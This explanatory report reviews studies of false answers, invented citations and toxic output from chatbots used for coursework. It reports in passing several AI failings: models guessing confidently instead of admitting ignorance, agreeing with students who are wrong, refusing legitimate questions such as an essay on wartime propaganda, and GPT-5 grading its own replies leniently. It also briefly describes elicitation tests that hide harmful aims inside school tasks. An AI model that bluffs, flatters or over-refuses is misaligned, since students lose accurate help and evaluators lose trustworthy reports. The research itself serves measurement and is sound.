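# Misinformation and toxic output from general-purpose chatbots used for coursework: what studies have measured

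## What counts as misinformation or toxic output, and how is it measured?

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer typed questions on any subject. Each runs on a language model, a system that has learned from a large amount of text which words are likely to follow others, and none has special knowledge of a particular student's course. When students use them for coursework, some of the answers are false, some cite books and articles that do not exist, and a very small number contain abuse. "Misinformation" covers false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to mislead, and "toxic output" covers text that people would find rude, hateful or abusive. Researchers have measured both, but their definitions and counting methods differ so much that two published error rates for the same chatbot may hardly be comparable.

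Students now commonly use AI for coursework. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) reports a poll of 1,003 students at four-year US colleges, completed in September 2026. According to Dartmouth's summary (2026), 61% of them use AI to explain difficult concepts. The largest survey, CSU's *Ahead of the Curve* (2026), covered 80,626 California State University students in fall 2025. Of these, 84% use ChatGPT and 53% use AI regularly, but respondents volunteered, and students with no interest in AI had less reason to reply. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* found that 57% of 3,801 US students used AI weekly in coursework in October 2025. In Britain, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 undergraduates in December 2025, and 94% said they use generative AI to help with assessed work.

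### Why a language model states falsehoods

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source material. The causes begin with pretraining, in which developers adjust a model until it predicts the next word of its training text well. This process doesn't label sentences as true or false. The model becomes good at things that follow patterns, such as spelling and grammar, but stays poor at isolated facts. It will complete "She was born on" with a date whether or not the training text contained the right one.

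Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, worked out a lower limit on the resulting errors. They start from an easier task than writing, which is sorting texts into valid ones and errors, when half of the examples are real texts and half are random errors. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every text: count the texts above a certain probability as valid and the rest as errors. A model that rarely writes errors must therefore also sort well, and the exact relation is

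error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it sorts as valid and their true total probability. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and pretraining tends to keep δ small. A model can't reliably tell right birthdays from wrong ones if they appear nowhere in its training text, so it makes errors when it writes them. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the share of such facts a model gets wrong should be at least the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

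The limit holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. But it applies to a model straight after pretraining, and developers then train the model further, partly to curb these errors, so the limit does not predict how often a finished chatbot is wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors survive that later training mainly because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, compares the model with a student who bluffs through an exam. The effect shows up on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than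 three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. If "I don't know" earned 75% of a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

Human ratings add to the problem because developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) credits Xu and colleagues (2024) with a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. If the proof is right, nobody can eliminate the problem entirely. But a result about all possible inputs is little help in estimating how often a chatbot will be wrong on the questions of a first-year chemistry course,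 so that rate has to be measured.

### What only the course knows

Better training would not give a chatbot the details of a particular course. Deadlines, grading rules, project specifications and a lecturer's own definitions are usually in documents that were not in its training text, and the details that were included go out of date, as *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) points out. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) compared answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the material of a programming course. Both models wrote code that followed the rules of the programming language, but much of it ignored the course's coding conventions, and some of it used a keyword that the course introduced only later.

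A course-grounded tutor is a chatbot instructed to answer from a course's own materials. Many such tutors use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds passages relevant to the student's question and the language model writes its answer from them. *Jill Watson* (Taneja, Maiti and colleagues, 2024) describes a virtual teaching assistant built at Georgia Tech that works this way from slides, notes and syllabi. When a student asks about a project deadline, it gives the date and the page of the syllabus that contains it. Retrieval gives an instructor control over the evidence behind an answer, but the model can still misread that evidence. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns that an answer can include a working link to a textbook passage and still explain the passage incorrectly.

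### Kinds of failure

A factual error is a statement that is false in any context. GPT-3.5 produced one in the programming course when it gave the time for inserting an item at a chosen position in a linked list as constant. That time grows with the length of the list.

A misleading answer is one that would send a student in a particular course the wrong way, even if it is true elsewhere. In *Supporting Self-Directed Learning with AI*, Szuch, Girdhar and DeOrio (2026) compared ChatGPT with their own tutor in a web-systems course at the University of Michigan. They counted an answer as misleading if it said anything untrue about the class project or suggested an approach they judged to be beyond the scope of the course. Some of those answers might satisfy a professional programmer, so a chatbot's rate of misleading answers will tend to be higher than its rate of factual errors.

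"Hallucination" is defined less consistently than either of these terms. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. In *EduGuard*, a paper on a tutor they built for introductory programming, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) use it for any claim presented as fact that the retrieved course evidence does not support. If a tutor correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but the course slides do not mention this, only Hossain and colleagues would count it as a hallucination. If the tutor repeats a false sentence from an outdated slide, only Kalai and colleagues would.

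A fabricated citation refers to a work that does not exist, while a wrongly detailed one refers to a real work but gives the wrong year, author, journal or link. Fabricated citations are often hard to spot because they combine real parts. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe an example in which the first author publishes on the subject, the co-authors have written with that author before, and the volume and page numbers suit the journal. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, starts the way that journal's DOIs do but does not lead to any article.

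Some references are hard to classify. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a dental journal citing a work of his that he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. One checker might call this reference fabricated and another garbled, so a study's headline rate depends on which rule its checkers follow. Naddaf and Quill describe a manual check that starts with the link or DOI, then moves to a web search and finally to the archive of the cited journal. Of the 100 publications that an AI tool had ranked most suspicious, 13 remained unclear after manual checking.

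Researchers usually measure toxic text with automatic classifiers, such as Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation service. Perspective returns a toxicity score, which estimates how likely people are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. A score of 0.8 means that a reader would probably object to the text, but it doesn't measure how severe the text is. Harmful content is a broader category, and much of it is polite. *EduZone* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tests models for use in schools, lists eight kinds, including help with illegal activity and encouragement of self-harm, and inappropriate language is only one of the eight. Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake, called over-refusal, in which they decline a legitimate question, for instance because a filter mistakes an essay on wartime propaganda for hate speech.

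### Who or what does the grading

For most coursework, the obvious grader is someone who has taught or taken the course, but how far to trust the grades depends on how the grading is set up. Szuch and colleagues put 93 real student questions to both chatbots and had two graduate students assess the answers. The graduate students split the questions between them, so their agreement could not be measured, and each knew which chatbot had written which answer. Hossain and colleagues had three graduate teaching assistants do a practice round to align their standards, then rate shuffled answers with the names removed.

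Where graders overlap, the simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers on which they give the same verdict. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), that figure was 92% for whether an answer was correct and only 62% for whether it was relevant. Percentages flatter graders when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

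κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each mark 90% of answers as correct at random, they will agree on about 82% of answers by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The κ statistic corrects for this. It is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, and by a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.8 is very good. If these two graders agreed on 92% of answers, κ would be about 0.56, which is respectable but not high. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and works for more than two graders. The three assistants in the *EduGuard* study reached 0.81 on correctness and 0.74 on whether the tutor had given a suitable amount of help.

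Because expert time is expensive, researchers also use software, such as entailment checks, which test whether a source passage supports an answer. Hossain and colleagues built one into their tutor. It splits an answer into single claims, finds the three most relevant course passages for each, and has a separate model estimate the probability that a passage implies the claim. A claim passes at 0.65 or above. This cut-off is a choice, and a different one would change how many claims pass. They acknowledge that the check can fail when verifying a claim requires running code.

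The most flexible automatic grader is another language model, which judges each answer alongside its question. Park and colleagues had Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash sort responses into four levels, from outright refusal to harmful help with no warning. Two people labelled 200 of the same responses, and their agreement with the model (κ) was 0.83 and 0.82, about as high as agreement between careful humans. However, the 200 responses came in equal numbers from the four levels, a mix that real conversations will not have. The same Gemini model also wrote the test requests and was one of the ten models tested, so any blind spot it has could affect the requests, its own responses and the grading. Language models used as judges may also favour confident answers, as people do, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists their use among the things that make the problem worse.

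### Per claim, per answer, per citation

A chatbot's error rate depends heavily on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gives ten answers with five claims each, and four of the fifty claims are false. If those four claims fall in three of the answers, the error rate is 8% per claim and 30% per answer. The per-claim rate suits a researcher comparing two systems, while a student deciding whether to trust a reply needs the per-answer rate.

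The gap between per-claim and per-answer error rates grows with the length of the answer. If each claim has an independent 8% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 34% chance of containing at least one falsehood (1 − 0.92⁵), and an answer with twenty claims has an 81% chance. A chatbot that writes longer answers will therefore have a higher per-answer error rate even if its claims are just as reliable.

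The error rate for citations also depends on the unit counted. Naddaf and Quill report at least one invalid reference in 65 of about 4,000 sampled publications. The rate per reference must be far lower, since one paper may cite fifty works. Declined questions affect the rate too. If a chatbot answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right, its accuracy over all the questions is 45%, but it has misinformed the student 15 times, which is 15% of the questions and 25% of the answers.

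Any rate also applies only to one model at one date, which is easy to miss because papers appear long after the models they test. The comparison chatbot in *EduGuard*, published in July 2026, runs on a version of GPT-4o-mini from July 2024.

### Ordinary use and elicitation tests

Researchers can collect chatbots' ordinary answers to students, or they can write requests meant to draw out bad output. Logs of ordinary use are the better guide to what students will encounter, but errors in them can be hard to identify. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) sorted undergraduates' real conversations and included a category for answers that were wrong, contradictory or off target. Many of its examples are apologies from ChatGPT after a student objected. When a student believes a wrong answer, there is no objection or apology to flag it, so someone who knows the subject has to reread the answers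 to find the error. An apology is also weak evidence of an error, because chatbots learn partly from raters who like agreement and may agree with a student who is wrong.

Measuring rare toxic output takes a large sample. If 3,000 logged answers contain no abuse, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. Classifiers can also inflate the rate. Suppose 10 answers in 10,000 are abusive, and a classifier catches all of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 110 answers, so the measured rate will be 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. When abuse is this rare, the measured rate mostly reflects the classifier's false positives unless people read the flagged answers.

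An elicitation test tries to provoke harmful output instead of waiting for it to appear in ordinary use. Park and colleagues had a language model write requests that hide a harmful aim inside a school task, some as single messages and some as conversations of up to five turns that adapt to the chatbot's replies. This lets them compare ten models on equal terms and see which kinds of request get through. The result is the share of deliberate attempts that succeed, which rises with the skill and persistence of whoever is attempting. To estimate the chance that a student with an ordinary question will see something harmful, researchers would also need to know how often students make such requests, which the test does not measure.

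## How often are chatbots wrong on course questions?

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Purdue University researchers Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. They took 517 questions from a March 2023 copy of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and typed each one into the free version of ChatGPT. That version ran on GPT-3.5, although paying users could already choose the stronger GPT-4.

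Two of the researchers compared each answer, sentence by sentence, with the accepted reply on Stack Overflow, official documentation and tutorials. On a trial set of 20 answers, their agreement was 0.83 on Fleiss's kappa, and they then divided the remaining answers between them. They counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence in it was wrong, so the 52% is the share of answers with at least one error.

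ChatGPT's most common fault was misunderstanding the question, which happened in 54% of its incorrect answers. For example, when asked how to use public and private access modifiers, it described the benefits of encapsulation, a related idea. False statements of fact appeared in 36% of the incorrect answers and faulty code in 28%. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer reports immediately. Most of the rest were wrong logic or calls to functions that did not exist or did something else.

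Programmers tend to post on Stack Overflow when the documentation hasn't answered their question, so its questions are probably harder than those in a first-year class. The 52% figure may therefore overstate how often GPT-3.5 gave beginners wrong answers.

### University exams, 2023 and 2024

The largest early test on real course material came from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions in English and French from the exams, assignments and exercises of 50 courses. They put each question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight ways and took the most frequent answer. GPT-4 was right on 65.8% of the questions and GPT-3.5 on 52.2%. At the time, GPT-4 required a subscription, so students on the free plan had a model that was about 14 percentage points less accurate on these questions.

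Accuracy depended partly on the prompt. GPT-4 answered 55.9% of questions correctly when the researchers simply asked them and 65.1% when they told it to reason first. For 85.1% of questions, at least one of its eight attempts was right. A student would reach that figure only by recognising the correct answer among several, which students who need the chatbot's help often can't do.

Borges and colleagues checked multiple-choice answers against the answer key and had GPT-4 itself grade the open answers on a four-step scale. On a sample that people also graded, GPT-4's grades were about 2.75% higher than theirs. The true error rates were therefore probably a little over one in three for GPT-4 and a little under one in two for GPT-3.5.

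GPT-4 did well in courses that require code or text, such as software engineering, and worse in courses full of mathematical derivations. In bachelor's courses, its accuracy was 38 points lower on questions that instructors called "very hard" than on those they called "very easy". *SciEx* (2024), a set of university computing exams, showed a sharper version of this split. The models of the time easily answered questions that a student could answer by memorising the lectures, but they miscounted the words in a text and had trouble comparing numbers. All of them except GPT-4V and Claude failed an exam that required proofs.

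GPT-3.5 averaged about a C+ on law exams that University of Minnesota professors graded blind, according to the review in *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026). Its essays were well organised and stated many rules correctly, but they often missed the central issue in the question. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. Legal scholars warned that the legal texts used to train a model may have included the questions.

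### Physics and the reading of images

Physics teachers have long used concept inventories, which are standard multiple-choice tests of whether students understand an idea. These tests are convenient for measuring chatbots' accuracy because each question has an agreed answer and researchers can ask it many times.

In *AI is ready, but are the students?*, Stone, Zhang and Utter (2026) gave GPT-5 a 26-item test on reading graphs of position, velocity and acceleration. They asked each item 60 times, each time in a new conversation, and compared the results with scores that an earlier study had published for GPT-4. GPT-5 averaged 84% correct per item, compared with 43% for GPT-4. It answered 15 of the items correctly every time, including one that GPT-4 had got right in only 1.6% of attempts. On another item, the score fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered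 as answer choices.

The motion-graph test dates from 1994 and its questions have circulated for decades, so some of the gain could come from a model having seen the questions, or discussions of them, in training. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out with a 21-item test on relative motion that nobody had put online. Between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026, they submitted each item 30 times, as a screenshot, to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They also had results from 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento.

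The researchers first ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off, so it answered without long hidden working beforehand. They then repeated the test at medium and high reasoning levels. Both Gemini models reasoned by default. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the whole test and for four of its items.

| Item | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, medium | GPT-5.2, high | Students |
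|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 items | 97 | 89 | 73 | 85 | 86 | 62 |
| Drone seen from a boat | 93 | 40 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 84 |
| Water in a container on a frictionless slope | 100 | 100 | 7 | 60 | 90 | 21 |
| Water in a container on a rough slope | 57 | 33 | 3 | 23 | 13 | 39 |
| Pendulum in free fall | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 31 |

On average every model beat the students, but on the drone item the students beat every model except Gemini 3 Flash. In that item a boat travels along a river while a drone flies straight across it, and the question is how fast the drone moves as seen from the boat. The two motions are at right angles, so if the drone's speed is v and the boat's is u, the drone's speed relative to the boat is √(v² + u²), which is always more than v. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 answered in all 30 runs that the answer couldn't be determined without knowing the speeds, because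 it wrongly described the drone as flying partly along the river and then applied the correct physics to that description.

Tufino and colleagues coded all 1,890 responses, separating misread drawings from mistakes in physics, and most of the errors were misread drawings. Reasoning hardly helped with those, because a longer calculation from a misread drawing is still wrong. It did help with the pendulum, where GPT-5.2 had described the picture correctly but got the physics wrong.

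Chatbots also gave right answers with wrong explanations. On the frictionless-slope item, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of its 30 responses but chose the correct option every time, because the misreading affected only one of the wrong options. A multiple-choice test would mark all 30 responses correct, but a student who asked why would often get a false explanation. These accuracy figures probably overstate how reliable chatbots are for coursework, where students often want the explanation.

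When a model got a question wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer repeatedly, so asking again would not expose many of the errors. Students' wrong answers were spread across several options.

### Business: case questions and research findings

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), researchers marked chatbots' answers to 615 open-ended case questions against instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% of the available credit, GPT-5.4 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 81.6%. All three did best and worst in the same disciplines. The scores include partial credit, with each point in the marking scheme counted separately, so an answer that earns 88% may still lack the step on which the case depends. The share of answers that met every point was much lower. Another study of business subjects reached different results, largely because it set different tasks.

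Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management journal articles was true or false. They asked each question ten times with the same wording and counted an answer as right if it matched the article's finding. According to *AI gets a D*, Washington State University's summary of the work, the researchers used the free versions of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in mid-2024, and GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time in mid-2025.

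The overall figure hides a strong lean towards "true". When the article had found no support for a hypothesis, GPT-5 mini correctly called it false only 16.4% of the time. To allow for guessing, Cicek and colleagues reduced the 80% to an "effective" 60%, since (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6. But that correction assumes that a guesser would be right half the time, and most of these hypotheses had found support. Their own numbers show roughly how many. If s is the share of supported hypotheses and a the accuracy on them, then

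0.80 = s × a + (1 − s) × 0.164

Since a cannot exceed 1, s must be at least 0.76. Answering "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76%, and GPT-5 mini scored at most four points higher.

ChatGPT was more consistent than accurate. In 2025 it gave the same verdict all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses, up from 80.2% the year before. It was right every time on 72.9% of the hypotheses and wrong every time on 13.9%. On the remaining 13% or so, its verdict varied, so the answer a student received depended on chance.

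Predicting what a study found differs from explaining what a textbook contains, and published findings can themselves be wrong, as Cicek and colleagues acknowledge. The chatbot's tendency to answer "true" is still a concern for coursework, because a student who asks it to confirm a mistaken belief is doing much the same thing as the researchers who asked it about unsupported hypotheses.

### Students' own programming questions

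Exam questions include everything needed to answer them, but a student's question may be vague, refer to half-finished code, or ask about the wrong part of the problem. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026) collected 170 questions that students had asked on a Python course's online platform in 2023–24. An expert wrote a model answer to each, with hints rather than complete solutions.

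A language model then scored every chatbot's answer from 0 to 5 according to how many of the expert's main points it covered. On 100 trial answers, its score matched a human expert's 55% of the time and was within one point 92% of the time. The model's average score over many answers is more reliable than any single score.

The judge also scored the replies that teaching staff had written to 134 of the questions during the course, which averaged 2.93. Gemma-27B, a 2024 model that a university can run on its own computers, averaged 1.82. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 3.3. Among the recent commercial models from different companies that Van Mullem and colleagues compared, only GPT-5 mini scored below the staff. The share of answers scoring at least 3 was 59% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 65% for the staff and 82% for Gemini 3 Flash.

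Roughly one answer in six from Gemini 3 Flash missed a good deal of what the expert thought the student needed. This is not strictly an error rate, because an incomplete answer can be true, and the staff were writing under time pressure. The test also favoured the chatbots by giving them the student's code, the assignment and the failing tests along with the question, which is more than many students would paste in. The researchers had also refined the chatbots' instructions using the same course data and an earlier Gemini model, so the Gemini scores in particular may be somewhat too high.

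### Replying to a student's mistake

When a student asks a chatbot what went wrong in their work, the chatbot has to solve the problem and read the student's solution correctly. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) measured factual errors in 1,000 such replies per model, on maths problems ranging from school arithmetic to simple algebra. GPT-5, which judged the replies, rated 96.2% of its own as free of factual errors, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model from the same company.

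The two models differed most when the student's solution contained a mistake. In those cases, 97.5% of GPT-5's replies were factually sound, compared with only 15.9% of GPT-4.1-nano's. Typical errors were getting a number from the problem wrong or inventing a detail of the student's solution.

GPT-5 may have been lenient when it graded its own replies in this study. It rated 76% of its own sound replies as giving the student a clear next step, while a separate evaluation model rated only 20% of them that way, apparently because many gave away the full solution. People also compared a small sample, and their preferences agreed better with the separate model (κ = 0.52) than with GPT-5 (κ = 0.44). GPT-5's 96.2% may therefore be too high, though leniency alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 58 points. The "students" were also mostly language models, and real students write less tidily.

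A model can also fail by missing faulty reasoning behind a student's correct answer. For (−8) − (−5), a student might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. That answer is correct, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, tested whether models detect such reasoning, using pupils' expert-labelled explanations from a school mathematics platform.

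Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of the 61 test cases in which a response reached the right answer through bad reasoning, though with so few cases the true figure could be between 72% and 91%. Because only about 1.6% of ordinary responses have this flaw, it would raise about four false alarms for every real case in ordinary use. Two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, caught about as many cases but failed to recognise sound reasoning in 32% and 45%, respectively, of the responses that contained it. These errors can lead a student to trust a method that will fail next time or to doubt one that works.

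### The trend across model generations

The next table gives each result as the share of answers that were wrong. The comparison is rough because the figures for the business cases and the open EPFL questions are closer to marks lost, and the figure for the Python questions is the share of answers scoring below 3 out of 5.

| Study | Questions | Model | Date | Grader | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
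| Kabir and colleagues | 517 from Stack Overflow | GPT-3.5 | 2023 | Researchers | 52% |
| Borges and colleagues | 5,579 from 50 courses | GPT-3.5 | 2023 | Answer key, GPT-4 | 48% |
| Borges and colleagues | The same | GPT-4 | 2023 | Answer key, GPT-4 | 34% |
| Stone and colleagues | 26 on motion graphs | GPT-4 | Published 2024 | Answer key | 57% |
| Stone and colleagues | The same | GPT-5 | Published 2026 | Answer key | 16% |
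| Tufino and colleagues | 21 on relative motion | GPT-5.2, high reasoning | Published 2026 | Answer key | 14% |
| Tufino and colleagues | The same | Gemini 3 Flash | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | Answer key | 3% |
| Cicek and colleagues | 719 business hypotheses | GPT-3.5 | Mid-2024 | Published findings | 24% |
| Cicek and colleagues | The same | GPT-5 mini | Mid-2025 | Published findings | 20% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | 615 business cases | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Published 2026 | Instructors' solutions | 12% |
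| Van Mullem and colleagues | 170 from Python students | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Published 2026 | Language model | 41% |
| Van Mullem and colleagues | The same | Gemini 3 Flash | Published 2026 | Language model | 18% |
| Petukhova and colleagues | 1,000 replies to maths work | GPT-4.1-nano | Published 2026 | GPT-5 | 62% |
| Petukhova and colleagues | The same | GPT-5 | Published 2026 | GPT-5 | 4% |

In each pair of older and newer models tested on the same questions, the newer model made fewer errors. Comparisons down the whole column mean little because the questions differ. Newer models also did better on other exams. On one of the software-testing certificates in *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.

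The size of the gain varies widely. Errors on motion graphs fell by 41 points in about two years, while errors on business hypotheses fell by less than four points in one year. A plausible reason is that a better model can work out what a graph shows from the graph itself, but can't work out what a particular marketing experiment found by reasoning alone. GPT-5 mini is also a small model, so OpenAI's best model of mid-2025 might have scored higher.

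Averages also hide items that get worse. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, less than four months after its release, so Tufino and colleagues reran their test on its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy on one item rose from 13% to 100%, while accuracy on the drone item fell from 40% to 17%. The settings had also changed slightly, so the new model may not be the only cause. Even so, an instructor who finds that a chatbot handles an exercise well cannot assume that the next version will.

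None of the studies in the table covers medicine, history, languages or essay writing. An error rate from physics would be a poor guide to these subjects, since much of the work in them has no answer key.

### What makes an error more likely

Chatbots make more errors on rare topics. In the Purdue study, 58% of ChatGPT's answers to the least-viewed Stack Overflow questions were wrong, compared with 45% for the most-viewed. The rate was also 58% for questions posted after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with 47% for older ones. It did not differ significantly between questions asking for an explanation, a procedure or a repair to broken code. The differences by popularity and age fit the argument by Kalai and colleagues that models make more errors on facts that training text rarely mentions. A student in a specialised final-year seminar can therefore expect more errors than one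 in a large introductory course, even from the same chatbot.

Newer models have reduced this weakness but not removed it. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. All seven scored about 92–96% on questions from MMLU, a widely used exam of general academic knowledge, but about 12–63% on AA-Omniscience, which tests how reliable a model's knowledge is across fields.

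Images were the main source of error in both physics tests, and these errors can be hard to spot because the rest of the answer can look sound. A student who describes the relevant facts of a diagram in words, such as "the drone flies at right angles to the boat", removes the step where GPT-5.2 went wrong, though neither team tested this remedy.

Wording can mislead a model even when the picture is simple. The English version of one relativity item described a frame of reference as "comoving", a term with a special meaning in Einstein's theory, and GPT-5.2 answered it wrongly in 97% of runs. After the researchers changed the word to "attached", the model was wrong in 20%. Among students, who saw the item in the original Italian, 87% answered correctly.

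Switching reasoning off generally raises the error rate. GPT-5.2 scored 12 points higher on the relativity test with reasoning on, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 6% lower on the Python questions with it off. Claude's answers also cost 47% less that way, which gives companies a motive to ration reasoning. But more reasoning does not always help. GPT-5.2 did worse at the high reasoning level than at medium on two items with difficult drawings, and a larger reasoning budget made Gemini 3 Flash slightly worse at judging pupils' explanations.

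Free versions tend to be weaker, as the EPFL comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 showed, and small models can be much weaker, as GPT-4.1-nano was at replying to mistakes. But price is an unreliable guide to quality. Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the lighter, cheaper Gemini 3 Flash on any item of the relativity test. On the Python questions, more expensive models tended to score higher, but the gain was small, and a typical answer cost about 4.2 US cents from the most expensive model against 0.5 cents from Gemini 3 Flash.

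### From test scores to a student's own question

Companies announce new models with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Researchers usually collect these scores through an API, which lets a program send questions directly to the model. Students use a website or an app, where the company adds hidden instructions and its own settings. Wang and colleagues asked the same questions through both routes, five times each, on nine benchmarks. Answers from the chat website were 3.4 percentage points less accurate on average, and repeated runs agreed 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

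GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 4.6 points lower on the website than through the API, about the same as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the website's hidden instructions to the API questions made the answers about as inconsistent as those on the website but did not close the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues could not check whether the website and the API used the same model, so a difference in models may explain part of the gap.

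The ranking of the seven versions also changed with the route. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.52. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where the scores were close together, so a student choosing between two good chatbots learns almost nothing from a lead of one or two points on such a test. Rankings were much more consistent where scores differed widely, with a correlation of 0.96 on AA-Omniscience.

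These tests used paid accounts with web search turned off or, in Gemini's case, with an instruction not to use it. Students who leave search on may get better answers about recent or obscure facts, and students on free plans may get worse answers in general.

The kind of question seems to matter more than the route, which accounts for a few points. Van Mullem and colleagues cite several studies in which current models solve nearly all the standard exercises in introductory programming courses, yet on students' own questions from such a course, the better models averaged between 3 and 4 out of 5. The two scales differ, so the results can't be compared directly. Still, a model that writes a correct program from a clear specification may give an unhelpful reply to a student who asks why the output is "always pretty close but not correct". In that case, one of the 170, the student had converted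 angles to radians without storing the result.

Newer models that score higher on exams also tended to score higher on the Python questions. Exam results are therefore a fair guide to which generation of model to use, though they poorly predict how often an answer will fail a particular student. A correct answer also does not guarantee learning. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) found that giving students in two university lectures ChatGPT's answers to multiple-choice questions, along with its explanations, did not improve their results in general.

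## How often do chatbots invent or garble sources?

A chatbot asked for sources can write the references from memory, or it can search the web and cite what it finds. When it works from memory, it produces a reference the way it produces any other text, by choosing likely next words. References are easy to imitate this way because they follow a rigid pattern of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers. Xu, Qiu and colleagues explain in *GhostCite* (2026) that a model learns which names, journals and technical terms tend to occur together in a field, and combines them. A paper at a 2025 machine-learning conference contained what looks like one of these references. It credits Alex Brown and James Wilson with an article on watermarks for source code in the *Journal of Software Engineering*, but Xu and colleagues could not find the article.

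Chatbots usually cite famous works correctly because references to them appear many times in the training text. Xu and colleagues repeated the same requests to 13 models and measured how often the same titles came back, on a scale from 0 (every title is new) towards 1 (the same titles every time). DeepSeek-V3.1, the most accurate of the models, scored 0.58 on real works and 0.23 on invented ones. References with recent dates are also more likely to be invalid. About 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, probably because few texts had cited the newest papers when the models' training ended. Kalai and colleagues argue that models tend to get birthdays wrong when they appear only once in the training text, and the same reasoning applies to rarely cited papers.

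Chatbots seldom give formal references unless asked. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 3,030 replies from ten models to academic questions that did not ask for sources, and none contained a formal reference. Students are therefore most likely to encounter invented works when they ask for a reading list or a referenced essay.

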